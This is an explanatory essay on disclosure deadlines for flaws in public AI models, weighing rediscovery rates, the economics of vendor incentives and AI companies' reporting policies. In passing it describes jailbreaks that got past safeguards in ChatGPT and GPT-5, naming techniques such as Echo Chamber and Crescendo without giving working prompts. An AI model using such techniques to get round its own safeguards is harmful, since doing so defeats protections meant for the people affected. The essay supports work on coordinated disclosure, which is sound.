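# Disclosure Deadlines for Flaws in Public AI Models: The Arguments For and Against

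## What a disclosure deadline for an AI model flaw is

A disclosure deadline is a date, chosen in advance, on which someone who has found a flaw in a product tells the public about it. Security researchers have set such deadlines for software since at least 2000. The question of whether deadlines also suit AI models that anyone can use is newer, and the answer depends partly on how models differ from ordinary programs.

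The finder is the person or team that discovers a flaw. In one case, the finder was David Kuszmar, who found a way to make ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot, produce material that OpenAI had built safeguards to block. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report, he contacted the company shortly afterwards, and OpenAI sent him on to Bugcrowd, a commercial platform that takes in bug reports for its clients. He also tried several US authorities. On 30 January 2025, CERT/CC published a formal notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, is a coordinator, a third party that passes reports to the affected developers and arranges the publication date.

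Anyone with an ordinary account who finds a similar flaw has the same choices. They can write to the developer (the company or group that makes the model) and wait, report the flaw to a coordinator, or warn other companies whose models may share it. They can also post the method on social media straight away, publish a description that leaves the method out, or never tell anyone. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *FLARE-AI* that many jailbreaks end up on social media, and they partly blame the reporting channels. They surveyed twelve channels run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Nine allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations, and only three let the finder stay anonymous. Many of the AI flaw researchers they spoke to did not know what channels existed.

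### What counts as a flaw

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. "Flaw" is a broader term, which Longpre and colleagues define as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a stated or implied policy on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. A chatbot that leaks personal data has a flaw, and so does a hiring model that favours one group against its developer's stated aims.

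The wider notion comes from *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, in which Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. They chose a wider term because "vulnerability" leaves too much out. CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers weaknesses whose exploitation damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. That definition easily covers leaked data but not a biased answer, and it covers a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions only if the definition is stretched. Usage is loose, however, and CERT/CC did call Kuszmar's find a vulnerability.

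Under that definition, what counts as a flaw depends on what the developer promised in the model card, a document that sets out a model's intended uses and known limits. One of the proposal's sample statements describes a language model with no protections, for which attacks through the prompt are out of scope. A developer could therefore try to escape every report by promising nothing, so Cattell and colleagues include a "common use" clause, which brings widespread uses of a model into scope even if its developer never planned for them.

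In the procedure that Cattell and colleagues call Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the finder submits examples of inputs and the unacceptable outputs they produced. The developer checks that the examples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour violates the model card. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the finder cannot see. After a report is accepted, automatic checks rerun the examples from time to time, because a problem that disappears in one version of a model can return in the next. Most of the procedure concerns who decides whether a report is valid, and very little of it concerns dates. Cattell and colleagues' example of good practice follows the software convention. Researchers who had found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT told OpenAI privately and published only after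 90 days.

The software convention assumes that somebody can write, test and ship a repair. For a model, the remedy may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, according to the same proposal. Models also make mistakes anyway, so one bad answer proves little. Repair also depends on how the developer has released the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can change it for all users at once, often without telling them. An open-weight model has files that anyone can download and run. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall or remotely repair copies that people have already downloaded.

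A flaw in an AI model, such as a jailbreak, is different from a software bug that a model finds. AI systems now discover large numbers of bugs in browsers, operating systems and other programs, and much recent news about deadlines concerns those bugs. For example, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut its deadline for serious bugs in November 2026, the change applied to faults that Claude finds in other organisations' software, and not generally to bugs that outside researchers report to Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

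Anyone with access to a public model can also look for its flaws. A person can type a question into a chatbot and read the answer without source code or the developer's permission. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do. A particular flaw may still be hard to find, but the developer cannot restrict the search to people it chooses.

### Telling the developer and telling the public

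"Prompt disclosure" can mean telling the developer promptly or telling the public promptly, and arguments for one are often mistaken for arguments for the other. The dispute is over when to tell the public. Almost nobody who wants a flaw fixed objects to telling the developer at once, and companies ask for it. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google promises a prompt response and a fix within a sensible time, and in return wants reasonable notice before a finder publishes.

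Full disclosure means publishing the details as early as possible, without waiting for a fix. In the pure form, the developer learns of the flaw when everyone else does. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer privately first and publishing after a period for repair. During that period, called the embargo, those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it. Indefinite secrecy means never publishing, either out of caution or because the finder wants to use or sell the flaw. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* places coordinated disclosure between telling everyone everything immediately and never telling anyone anything, and reports that earlier research found neither extreme best for society.

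TechTarget's *vulnerability disclosure* lists conditions that organisations set before a finder may publish: the organisation has fixed the flaw, a certain time has passed since the report, the finder has given some days' notice, or both sides have agreed on a date. Only the passage of time amounts to a deadline. If the condition is a fix, coordinated disclosure can become indefinite secrecy, because a developer can keep a flaw secret by never repairing it. A strict deadline prevents this by setting a publication date that holds whether or not the developer has fixed the flaw, with few exceptions, all stated beforehand.

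### The parts of a deadline

The length of a disclosure deadline in days means little by itself. The best-documented example of such a deadline is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a team of Google security analysts. The team applied it to the software bugs it found between 2021 and November 2026, when it announced that a stricter rule with shorter periods would follow.

Policies differ on when a disclosure deadline starts running. Project Zero counts from the day it notifies the vendor, the company that makes the software. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists bugs reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. CERT/CC's published policy counts from the initial report, while its guide to its own process counts from the first attempt to contact the vendor. The difference matters when a report goes astray. If a developer sends a finder on to a reporting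 platform, as OpenAI did with Kuszmar, the two sides may disagree by weeks about when the deadline period began.

A deadline can be the same length for every flaw, which is simple, or it can depend on the repair needed, on the grounds that a design error takes longer to fix than a coding mistake. Many flaws in models look more like design errors, at least when fixing them requires retraining.

How a fix affects the publication date matters as much as the length of the deadline, and Project Zero has changed its rule on this more than once. If a vendor fixed a bug on day 47, before 2020 the team could publish as soon as the fix was out. From 2020 it waited the full 90 days by default, whether or not a fix was out, as ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes. Under the 90+30 rule it published on day 77, 30 days after the fix, which gave users time to install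 it, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* explains. If a bug was still unfixed on day 90, the team published it that day.

It is harder to say when a deadline should stop running if the flaw is in a model. Cattell and colleagues observe that models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, that users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the problem once the developer has changed the model. A developer might block only the prompt in the report and leave the underlying behaviour unchanged. Any deadline that allows for a fix therefore needs a definition of a fix and someone to check that the developer has met it.

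Exceptions can move the publication date earlier or later. Under the 90+30 rule, a vendor that needed up to 14 more days could ask for a grace period, and publication then fell on day 120. If there was evidence that attackers were already using the bug, the deadline was seven days instead of 90. Both sides could also agree to publish early. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows more discretion. CERT/CC may move the date in either direction if the flaw is being actively exploited, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the repair requires changes to an established standard.

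The remaining choice is how much detail to publish. A finder can announce only that a flaw exists. Project Zero began a trial of this approach in July 2025, saying it would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). A fuller notice describes the flaw but leaves out the exploit, the working code that takes advantage of it, and a complete notice includes both. These levels are fairly distinct for software but less so for a jailbreak, because the exploit is often just text, and a description clear enough for a reader to check the claim may be clear enough for the reader to repeat the jailbreak.

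### How software got its deadlines

The early rules date from 2000. In June of that year, a hacker and security consultant who used the name rain forest puppy announced a personal policy on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers. Vendors had been complaining that nobody gave them a chance, or that researchers were breaking some unwritten standard of notice, and *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000) was meant to replace such claims with concrete guidelines. The October 2000 version gave a vendor five working days to reply, but set no deadline for repair. A vendor that stayed in touch could expect as much time as the fix reasonably needed, while one that went silent could expect publication. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) also objected to alerts without full details, on the grounds that they had set other researchers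 looking for the same problem, and those researchers might not follow the policy. The same month, CERT/CC (2000) adopted a deadline of 45 days from the initial report, whether or not a patch was ready, though it still declined to publish exploits, as Government Technology reported at the time. The current policy keeps the 45 days. In it, CERT/CC argues that this is already a tough target for a large organisation, but that without some responsible route to publication, finders often feel they have no choice but to go public to make the vendor act.

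Ten years later Google's security team made the argument that most later deadlines rest on. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010) wrote that vendors were invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while malicious parties rediscovered the same bugs with the same tools. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for a critical bug in widely used software, and conceded that security people had reached no consensus on which disclosure policy is safer for users. They later clarified that the limit was meant to cap how long users went without enough information to protect themselves, for instance by switching a service off, and not to punish slow vendors. Google created Project Zero in 2014, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announce's Project Zero's Full 90-Day Disclosure Policy* (2020), and moved its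 own general limit to 90 days in February 2015. Ninety days has since been the industry's usual deadline for software bugs, and AI researchers adopted it from there.

### The arguments in brief

Supporters of prompt publication worry first about rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same flaw independently and uses it while the public knows nothing about it. They also argue that a fixed date gives the developer a reason to hurry, and that publication warns people the developer may never think to tell. These include downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model, and the makers of other models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the same failure may transfer to those other models.

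The argument for delay is that publishing a flaw gives a working method to people who would never have found it themselves. A jailbreak often takes little skill to copy, and fixing the flaw may take far longer than copying the method. If the model is open-weight, some copies will never be fixed.

The argument from unclear law is about the risk to finders. Finders who report a flaw privately reveal to the developer that they have been testing its model. If the law does not clearly protect good-faith testing, they take a risk by reporting and get little in return for staying silent afterwards. Cattell and colleagues consider legal protection for independent researchers essential. Those who make this argument conclude that developers have less right to expect finders to wait until there is a safe harbour, meaning a promise or legal rule that shields good-faith research from legal action or loss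 of access.

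## How likely others are to find the same flaw

Hardly anyone disputes that keeping a flaw secret protects users only from attackers who don't already know about it. Proponents of the rediscovery argument add that because anyone with an account can probe a public model, some attackers will soon find the flaw on their own. On this view, a finder who waits to disclose the flaw gives users very little protection while leaving them uninformed.

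The weak point in the argument is the claim that others will find the flaw "soon", which needs at least a rough estimate of how long they usually take. Anyone can search a public model for flaws, but we can't infer from this how many people are searching, how good they are or how long they need. If someone else usually finds the flaw within a week, a 90-day embargo mostly fails to keep it secret. If it usually takes them seven years, waiting 90 days adds almost no risk that someone else will find it before it is disclosed.

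### Putting a rate on it

Suppose that other people find a particular flaw at a constant rate r per day. On any day when nobody else has it yet, the chance that somebody finds it is then about r. The chance that it stays undiscovered for T days is e^(−rT), and the chance that at least one other person finds it within T days is:

P(T) = 1 − e^(−rT)

If r = 0.01 (roughly a one in a hundred chance each day), the probability P that someone else has found the flaw is 26% after 30 days and 59% after 90 days. The average wait is 1/r, or 100 days. If r is 0.001, the 90-day probability drops to 9%. If r is 0.1, the 30-day probability rises to 95%.

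The rate r covers everyone who is looking for flaws. Ten times as many searchers, or the same searchers with tools that work ten times as fast, would make r about ten times larger. But some searchers are honest and will probably just report the flaw if they find it again. If one rediscoverer in ten is an attacker, then with r = 0.01 the chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days is about 9%, rather than 59%. The share of rediscoverers who are attackers is very hard to observe, because attackers don't report the flaws they find.

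### The software estimates

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. Both concern software bugs, and they disagree.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits that a private research group had built between 2002 and 2016. The exploits relied on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are bugs with no public fix. Over the whole 14 years, other people found and made public about 40% of these bugs. Because an organisation with a stockpile of exploits would regularly discard those whose bugs had become public, Ablon and Bogart also looked at shorter windows, excluding bugs that were already public at the start of each one. The median share of bugs made public was 5.76% for one-year windows and 0.87% for 90-day windows.

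Those two figures help the case for secrecy. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* says that if government agencies have had similar experience, the benefits of prompt disclosure look relatively low. But a median across windows can be misleading when bugs become public in clusters. The median for 30-day windows was zero, even though bugs in the collection kept becoming public.

The same report contains a survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. It covers the 127 exploits with usable dates and gives an average life of 6.9 years. Ablon and Bogart judged that a constant rate fitted these data best, so the formula applies directly. It gives an r of about 0.0004 per day, or 13.5% in a year and 3.5% in 90 days. These are more than twice the headline figure for a year and about four times the one for 90 days. Part of the gap arises because the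 window method counts bugs of unknown status and bugs that disappeared when the vendor rewrote the code, while the survival analysis leaves both out.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports instead. They collected 2,679 records of serious bugs in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. A bug counted as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently. Overall, 12.7% were rediscovered, and the rate ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL (two of 57) to 21.9% for Android.

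These are revised figures. In the first version, Herr and colleagues relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels, but some of the labeled reports turned out to be automatic reports from Google's testing software or repeat reports from one person. They removed these but kept cases in which Google's software and an outsider had found the same bug. They reasoned that two parties using similar tools still count separately, and that attackers probably also have any tool that is widely available.

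| Estimate (software bugs) | Within about 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median share of the stockpile lost | 0.87% | 5.76% |
| Same data, constant rate worked out from the 6.9-year average life | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The two teams disagree mainly because they studied different bugs. The private group built exploits for use in operations. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different bugs than people who report what they find, and use different techniques. About 60% of the bugs in their sample were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied open-source projects that attract many bug hunters, some of whom work for rewards.

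The two teams also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a bug as rediscovered when it became public, so they missed any attacker who found one of the 207 bugs and kept quiet. The security blogger hboeck objects that nobody can know the true overlap without seeing what the other private groups hold. Herr and colleagues counted second reports to the vendor, which also misses silent attackers. Their count effectively stops when the vendor publishes a fix, because there is then little reason to report the bug again. Both methods therefore probably undercount rediscovery, although people who report the same bug under several names slightly inflate the second count.

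The Android data also don't fit a constant rate of rediscovery. Within a month of the first report, someone had rediscovered 13.9% of the bugs. At that pace the figure would reach 36% after three months and about 83% after a year, but the actual figures were 20.2% and 21.9%. Some of this levelling off must occur because the count stops once a bug is fixed. The rest probably comes from mixing easy bugs, which other people find within weeks, with hard ones that few people would ever find. If so, the formula with a single r overstates the risk of waiting when a flaw is hard to find and understates how quickly others find an easy one, for which a 90-day deadline is rather late.

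### What has changed since 2017

Both datasets predate the use of language models to look for bugs. Project Zero and Anthropic now cite faster rediscovery as a reason for shorter deadlines. Several events from 2026 lend their argument some support, though the events are less clear than some accounts imply.

In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a critical bug that let customers of an online shop pay nothing for their purchases. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the company replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand also quotes someone who sorts incoming reports and describes waves of nearly identical ones arriving within days of a first discovery with an AI tool. He asks how many other people found the shop's bug and kept quiet if ten honest researchers found it.

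Ten further reports in 42 days is about 0.24 a day. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a bug within a week of the first report is 81%, far above anything in the 2017 data. But we know about this bug because it drew so many reports, and a bug that only one person reported probably wouldn't have led to a blog post. To estimate a general rate from Anand's experience, we would need every report the company received over the same period, including those without duplicates.

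The second case is Dirty Frag, a flaw in Linux that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Hyunwoo Kim reported part of it to the Linux kernel's security team on 30 April 2026. On 7 May he shared the details with Linux distributors, under an embargo due to end on 12 May. Somebody else published exploit details within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready, and Kim then released everything.

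The Decoder describes this as independent discovery, which would make it a good example of rediscovery, but other accounts give reason for doubt. SANS Internet Storm Center reports only that an unrelated third party broke the embargo, and LWN, a news site for Linux developers, wrote at the time that nobody knew whether this was parallel discovery. Code Mastery Centre's *Dirty Frag Exposed* (2026) and an article by Reinhardt both say the third party worked backwards from a fix that was already public. These sources are weaker, but the first cites the third party's own description of the work. If they are right, the third party learned of the flaw from the fix and did not discover it independently.

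If people are finding the same flaws in parallel, an undisclosed flaw is at risk from the first day, but if they are reading fixes, the danger begins when the fix appears. In his other experiment, Anand turned published patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes with the help of a language model. Developers who change a hosted AI model do not normally publish anything comparable, so this part of the 2026 evidence applies poorly to flaws in models.

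Some open-source maintainers have considered giving up embargoes for any bug that a researcher finds with a language model. Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security mailing list in April 2026 that he was tempted to treat all such bugs as trivially discoverable by others. Dahlman (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that how easily others can find a bug depends on how the researcher found it, since a search that used a small model on a home computer is easier to repeat than one where a company spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing.

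That seems to me the right reading of the software evidence, and it fits the split between easy and hard bugs in the Android data.

 A finder who needed expensive computing has some reason to expect fewer rivals, at least until the price falls.

Stanley also worried that, because companies train their models on what users type, one researcher's work on a secret bug could help the next user find it. Dahlman thought training took too long for this to be the main concern. Embargoes on those mailing lists last at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a large model, and he thought even 90 days was probably too short.

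### Jailbreaks

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after internal and external testers had spent about 5,000 hours trying to break it, according to a spokesperson. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* reports that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken the model within a day. NeuralTrust said it needed three messages, using a technique it calls Echo Chamber, and Tenable said it needed four, using one similar to a technique called Crescendo. SPLX ran more than a thousand attack scenarios and reported success with some simple tricks.

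The three groups made their findings within a day, but they used different techniques, so whether they found the same flaw depends on what counts as "the same". If the flaw is the behaviour (the model gives out instructions it should withhold), several groups found it almost at once, but if it is the technique that produces the behaviour, each group may have found its own. This problem is smaller with software, because two reports usually count as duplicates when they lead to the same faulty code, and a model has no equivalent line of code to point to.

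The looser meaning matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to publish. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer can use any jailbreak that works, so keeping one technique secret protects very little if several others produce the same answer. This supports the argument against waiting, but it also weakens the case for publishing. Ablon and Bogart made the same point about software: if another bug is usually available, users gain only modest protection when a researcher discloses one and the vendor fixes it.

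We can't estimate a rate from the launch-day reports, either. Attention peaks when a company releases a major model, so the number of people searching on the first day is a poor guide to the number searching three months later. Two of the groups also started from known techniques. Trying a known technique on a new model is much quicker than inventing one, so a finder who used one should expect others to find the same flaw.

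Both 2017 estimates describe bugs in browsers, operating systems and other programs, so neither can be used as a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. To measure that rate, a developer would have to use something like Herr and colleagues' method, logging every report, deciding which ones describe the same flaw, and recording the time between the first report and the second. This method would still miss duplicates that finders posted on social media instead of reporting.

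Some researchers have justified publishing a flaw on the grounds that others would find it, without giving a rate of rediscovery. In the disclosure statement for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues defended publishing their attack partly because a dedicated team would be able to find it anyway. This leaves open when such a team would find it, and it doesn't apply to people who lack the skill or patience to find the attack but could copy it from a paper.

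### Findable is not the same as found

A flaw can go unnoticed for years even when anyone could look for it. Copy Fail, another Linux flaw from 2026, affected nearly every version going back to 2017, even though anyone can read Linux's source code. Heartbleed, a serious bug in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years. Herr and colleagues recount that two teams then found it within days of each other.

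Heartbleed complicates the arguments of both sides. The flaw went unreported for two years, which suggests that public access alone does not lead to quick discovery. It was then discovered twice within a few days, which suggests that finders do not work as independently as the formula requires. A new tool, a conference talk or a hint about where to look can lead several people to the same place at once. Announcements that name a product but withhold the details can cause the same problem by prompting other researchers to look for the flaw, as rain forest puppy complained in 2000.

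The attacker's skill also matters. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence agency can combine bugs that are hard to use, while less capable groups may have to wait for one that works immediately. In the private group's collection, Ablon and Bogart found that turning a known bug into a working exploit took a median of 22 days, and more than 90 days in a tenth of cases. This delay gives software users some extra time after an attacker finds a bug, although Anand's experiment suggests that it is shrinking. Jailbreaks often involve no such delay, because the prompt that reveals the flaw is usually the one that exploits it.

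So the finder has to estimate r from the available clues. Someone who found the flaw in an afternoon with a well-known technique should assume that others have found it too, which makes it hard to justify an embargo of several months as a way to keep the flaw secret. Someone with unusual expertise who spent months on a new technique can reasonably expect more time before others find it. Open-weight models make r harder to estimate because people can test them privately, whereas the developer of a hosted model can at least search its records for signs that someone else is using the same method.

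Even someone who worked hard to find a flaw should not be too confident that others will miss it. Copy Fail went unreported for nine years. According to The Decoder, a team then found it with an AI scan that took one hour.

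## Whether a deadline makes developers fix flaws sooner

If someone else could find a flaw at any time, users are safer the sooner the developer fixes it. Supporters of deadlines claim that developers work faster when they know the date the flaw will be made public. The same theory supports this claim for ordinary software and AI models. Some measurements also support it for ordinary software, but there are hardly any for AI models.

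### Who pays and who gets hurt

Repairing a flaw takes engineers' time and testing, and it delays the developer's other work. Most of the harm from an unrepaired flaw falls on other people. If a bug in payment software lets thieves take card numbers, the software company may lose some business, but it does not pay for every stolen card. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore tend to repair the bug later than it would if it had to pay for all the damage.

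A developer that expects a flaw to be published on a certain date has a reason to fix it before then, as long as it believes the finder will keep to the date. Once attackers can read about the flaw, each day without a fix does more harm than before, and some of that harm falls on the developer. Customers also learn who left the flaw open, and they can complain, sue or leave.

Developers may have less commercial reason to fix jailbreaks than software bugs. The victim of a software bug is usually a customer of the company that wrote the software, and may switch to a competitor. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what they asked for, and the person harmed, such as the target of a scam, may never have used the chatbot. The market therefore gives the developer little reason to fix the flaw, so outside pressure is more needed. But the threat of publication may add little pressure, because a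 published jailbreak may drive away few customers. A flaw that leaks users' data is closer to the software case, because it harms the developer's own users.

### The theory

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, turned this reasoning into an economic model with two players, a software vendor and a planner who acts in the public interest, such as CERT/CC. The planner first sets a protected period, during which it will not publish the bug. The vendor knows when the period ends and then chooses when to release a patch.

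A faster patch costs the vendor more, but a slower one leaves users open to attack for longer. During the protected period, the only attackers are people who find the bug themselves. After it ends, anyone who reads the notice can attack. The vendor and the planner both count the cost of the repair, but the vendor counts only part of the users' losses, while the planner counts all of them.

Arora, Telang and Xu show that the vendor typically releases the patch later than is best for society, and that the planner can make it release the patch sooner by shortening the protected period. Sometimes the vendor's best choice is to release the patch on the day the period ends.

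A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose that a repair finished on day t costs 3600/t, so that halving the time doubles the cost. Users lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret and 10 units a day once it is public. The developer bears a quarter of the users' losses, so it picks the day t that minimises:

3600/t + ¼ × (users' losses up to day t)

If nobody ever publishes the flaw, the developer's cost is lowest when it fixes the flaw on day 120. If the developer had to bear all the losses, it would choose to fix the flaw on day 60.

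| Publication date | Day of repair | Cost of repair | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 38 | 95 | 379 | 474 |
| Day 30 | 38 | 95 | 109 | 204 |
| Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Day 90 | 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Never | 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |

Publishing a flaw immediately produces the fastest repair but the worst result, because attackers know about the flaw for the whole 38 days the repair takes. Keeping it secret indefinitely avoids that, but the developer takes twice as long as it should. With a 60-day deadline, the developer repairs the flaw on day 60, because it would lose more than it would gain by delaying further. With a 30-day deadline, the developer still finishes on day 38, so the flaw is public for eight days before users get a repair.

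In this example, the best deadline falls from 60 days to about 38 if faster rediscovery makes the secret period four times as harmful. An even shorter deadline makes things worse, because the developer would rather miss it than pay for a faster repair. The theory therefore supports shorter deadlines when rediscovery speeds up, but only down to the point where developers stop meeting them.

Arora, Telang and Xu also considered the case where some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the affected feature. This gives the planner more leverage, so it sets a shorter protected period. The total cost can still go up, because the users who protect themselves can leave the others worse off. In another extension, where the vendor chooses how good the patch is, a longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch, although vendors often ask for more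 time on the grounds that a rushed patch is a bad one.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a different game, with vendors, a hacker, and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. The vendor discloses a bug by releasing the update that fixes it. Disclosure can be the best policy only when it takes the hacker little effort to search for unknown bugs, which again raises the question of how easily others can rediscover a flaw.

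Both analyses concern software, and the first assumes the vendor believes that the finder will publish on the deadline. An organisation that has published on time for years can make that threat credible, but a single finder with no track record may not be able to, especially if the developer has persuaded finders to wait before. Exceptions can also weaken the threat, so Project Zero (2019) grants its 14-day grace period only to a developer that commits to releasing the fix within that time, and gives no extension to one that expects to need longer.

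### What software vendors did

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued software bugs, and found that disclosing a bug made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day before disclosure, it would have about a 2.5% chance on any day afterwards, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

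Vendors also patched severe bugs faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors responded more slowly when somebody other than CERT/CC had disclosed the bug, which suggests that their speed depends on who discloses a bug as well as on the publicity. A second public dataset gave consistent results.

This is decent evidence that vendors hurry once a bug is public, but weaker evidence about deadlines, which are supposed to speed up patches before publication by threatening it. A vendor that rushed out a patch on day 44 to beat CERT/CC's 45-day limit would count as having patched without disclosure, which would make the measured effect too small. Finders and vendors also sometimes agree to publish because a patch is nearly ready, which makes the measured effect too large. Nobody assigned bugs to early or late publication at random, so it is hard to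 know which error is bigger.

In February 2015 Google reported that vendors had fixed 154 of the bugs that its Project Zero team had found, 85% of them within the team's 90-day deadline. It also reported that Adobe had met the deadline for all 37 bugs reported in its Flash software. Of the 73 bugs both reported and fixed since 1 October 2014, vendors had fixed 95% within the deadline. Google concluded that deadlines appeared to be working, "especially when enforced consistently".

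The rise from 85% to 95% is less impressive than it looks. Only about four and a half months had passed since the start of October, so any bug reported in December and already fixed by February necessarily counted as a success, while slower repairs from the same months were left out because vendors had not finished them.

Later figures cover longer periods. When Project Zero announced its 2020 policy, it said that 97.7% of its reports were fixed within the deadline, according to Security Magazine. Schoen (2022), writing for the team, covered 376 bugs reported between 2019 and 2021. Of the 346 fixed bugs in his main table, vendors fixed 84% by day 90, another 10% during the grace period, and 5% late. The share fixed by day 90 drops to about 78% if all 376 bugs are counted, including those that vendors declined to fix or had not yet fixed.

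Repairs also got faster, from an average of 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 to 54 days in 2020 and 52 days in 2021. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that researchers choose their own targets, so a change in what they study can look like a change in how vendors behave. A change in the mix of vendors explains part of the drop from 2019 to 2020. If each vendor's share of the reports had stayed at its 2019 level, the averages would have been about 58 days in 2020 and 53 in 2021. Most of the improvement remains after this correction, although the large "others" group contains different companies in different years.

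These figures show that most vendors can meet a 90-day deadline. They don't show how long the same vendors would have taken without one, since every bug in the set had the same deadline. Schoen suspects that vendors have become more used to deadlines and have learned from one another. He also concedes that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports unusually fast, both because they trust the team and because they know it will publish. Supporters of deadlines would expect the prospect of publication to speed up fixes, but vendors' trust in the team would have the same effect without a deadline.

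Project Zero's 2020 switch to waiting the full 90 days, even after a fix, was a rough test of whether rewarding early fixes speeds them up. A vendor that fixed a bug on day 20 now gave users 70 days to install the patch before attackers could read the details. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long vendors took to develop patches. The 90-day maximum had not changed, so this isn't evidence against deadlines themselves, but it does suggest that vendors respond less to finer adjustments of the incentive than a simple economic model would predict.

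Some of the delay has little to do with developers' motivation. Schoen found that in open-source browsers, where outsiders can see each step, developers took an average of 9 days to write and publish a fix in the code and another 37 days to get it to users. Chrome's developers needed about 5 days for the first step. He also suspects that Microsoft relied heavily on the grace period because it releases most security updates once a month. A deadline can lead a vendor to change its release schedule, but the change takes time.

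Deadlines can also encourage a vendor to release a superficial fix. Security Magazine reports that from 2020 Project Zero dealt with this by adding the details of an incomplete fix to the existing report, which might already be public, without giving the vendor a new 90-day deadline.

Disclosure can put pressure on developers without revealing technical details. In terms of the example above, naming vendors early, as Willis announced in 2025, raises the developer's share of the cost without raising the users' losses much, unless attackers can tell where to look from the name alone.

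### Whether AI developers respond in the same way

A deadline can speed up a repair only if the report reaches someone who can fix the flaw and agrees that it needs fixing. Software vendors spent decades building channels for such reports. Many AI companies have not finished building theirs, or have decided not to accept reports of jailbreaks through them.

The broadest survey is *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* by Piao, Li and Woods (2025). They searched for the reporting policies of 264 companies, which they took from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research company. They found no public reporting channel for 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

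The 36% figure overstates the problem for public models. The sample includes many companies that sell data science tools, and 68% of them had no channel. Only 8% of model providers, the companies that make the models themselves, had none. But having a channel does not mean that a company will accept a report about a model. Of the model providers, 48% mentioned AI flaws or included AI products in the scope of their policies.

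Companies accept reports of some kinds of flaws much more often than others. Piao and colleagues found that companies accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model through its answers) in 90% of cases, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) in 71%, harmful outputs in 45%, and jailbreaking in 27%. These percentages can only apply to the minority of companies whose policies discuss AI, so the share of all 264 companies that clearly invite jailbreak reports must be far lower than 27%.

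A company that has declared jailbreaks out of scope has not agreed to fix them, even if a finder sets a deadline. The finder can still publish when the deadline passes, but the company may regard the behaviour as a known limit of the model rather than an overdue repair. In that case, the deadline puts much less pressure on it to act.

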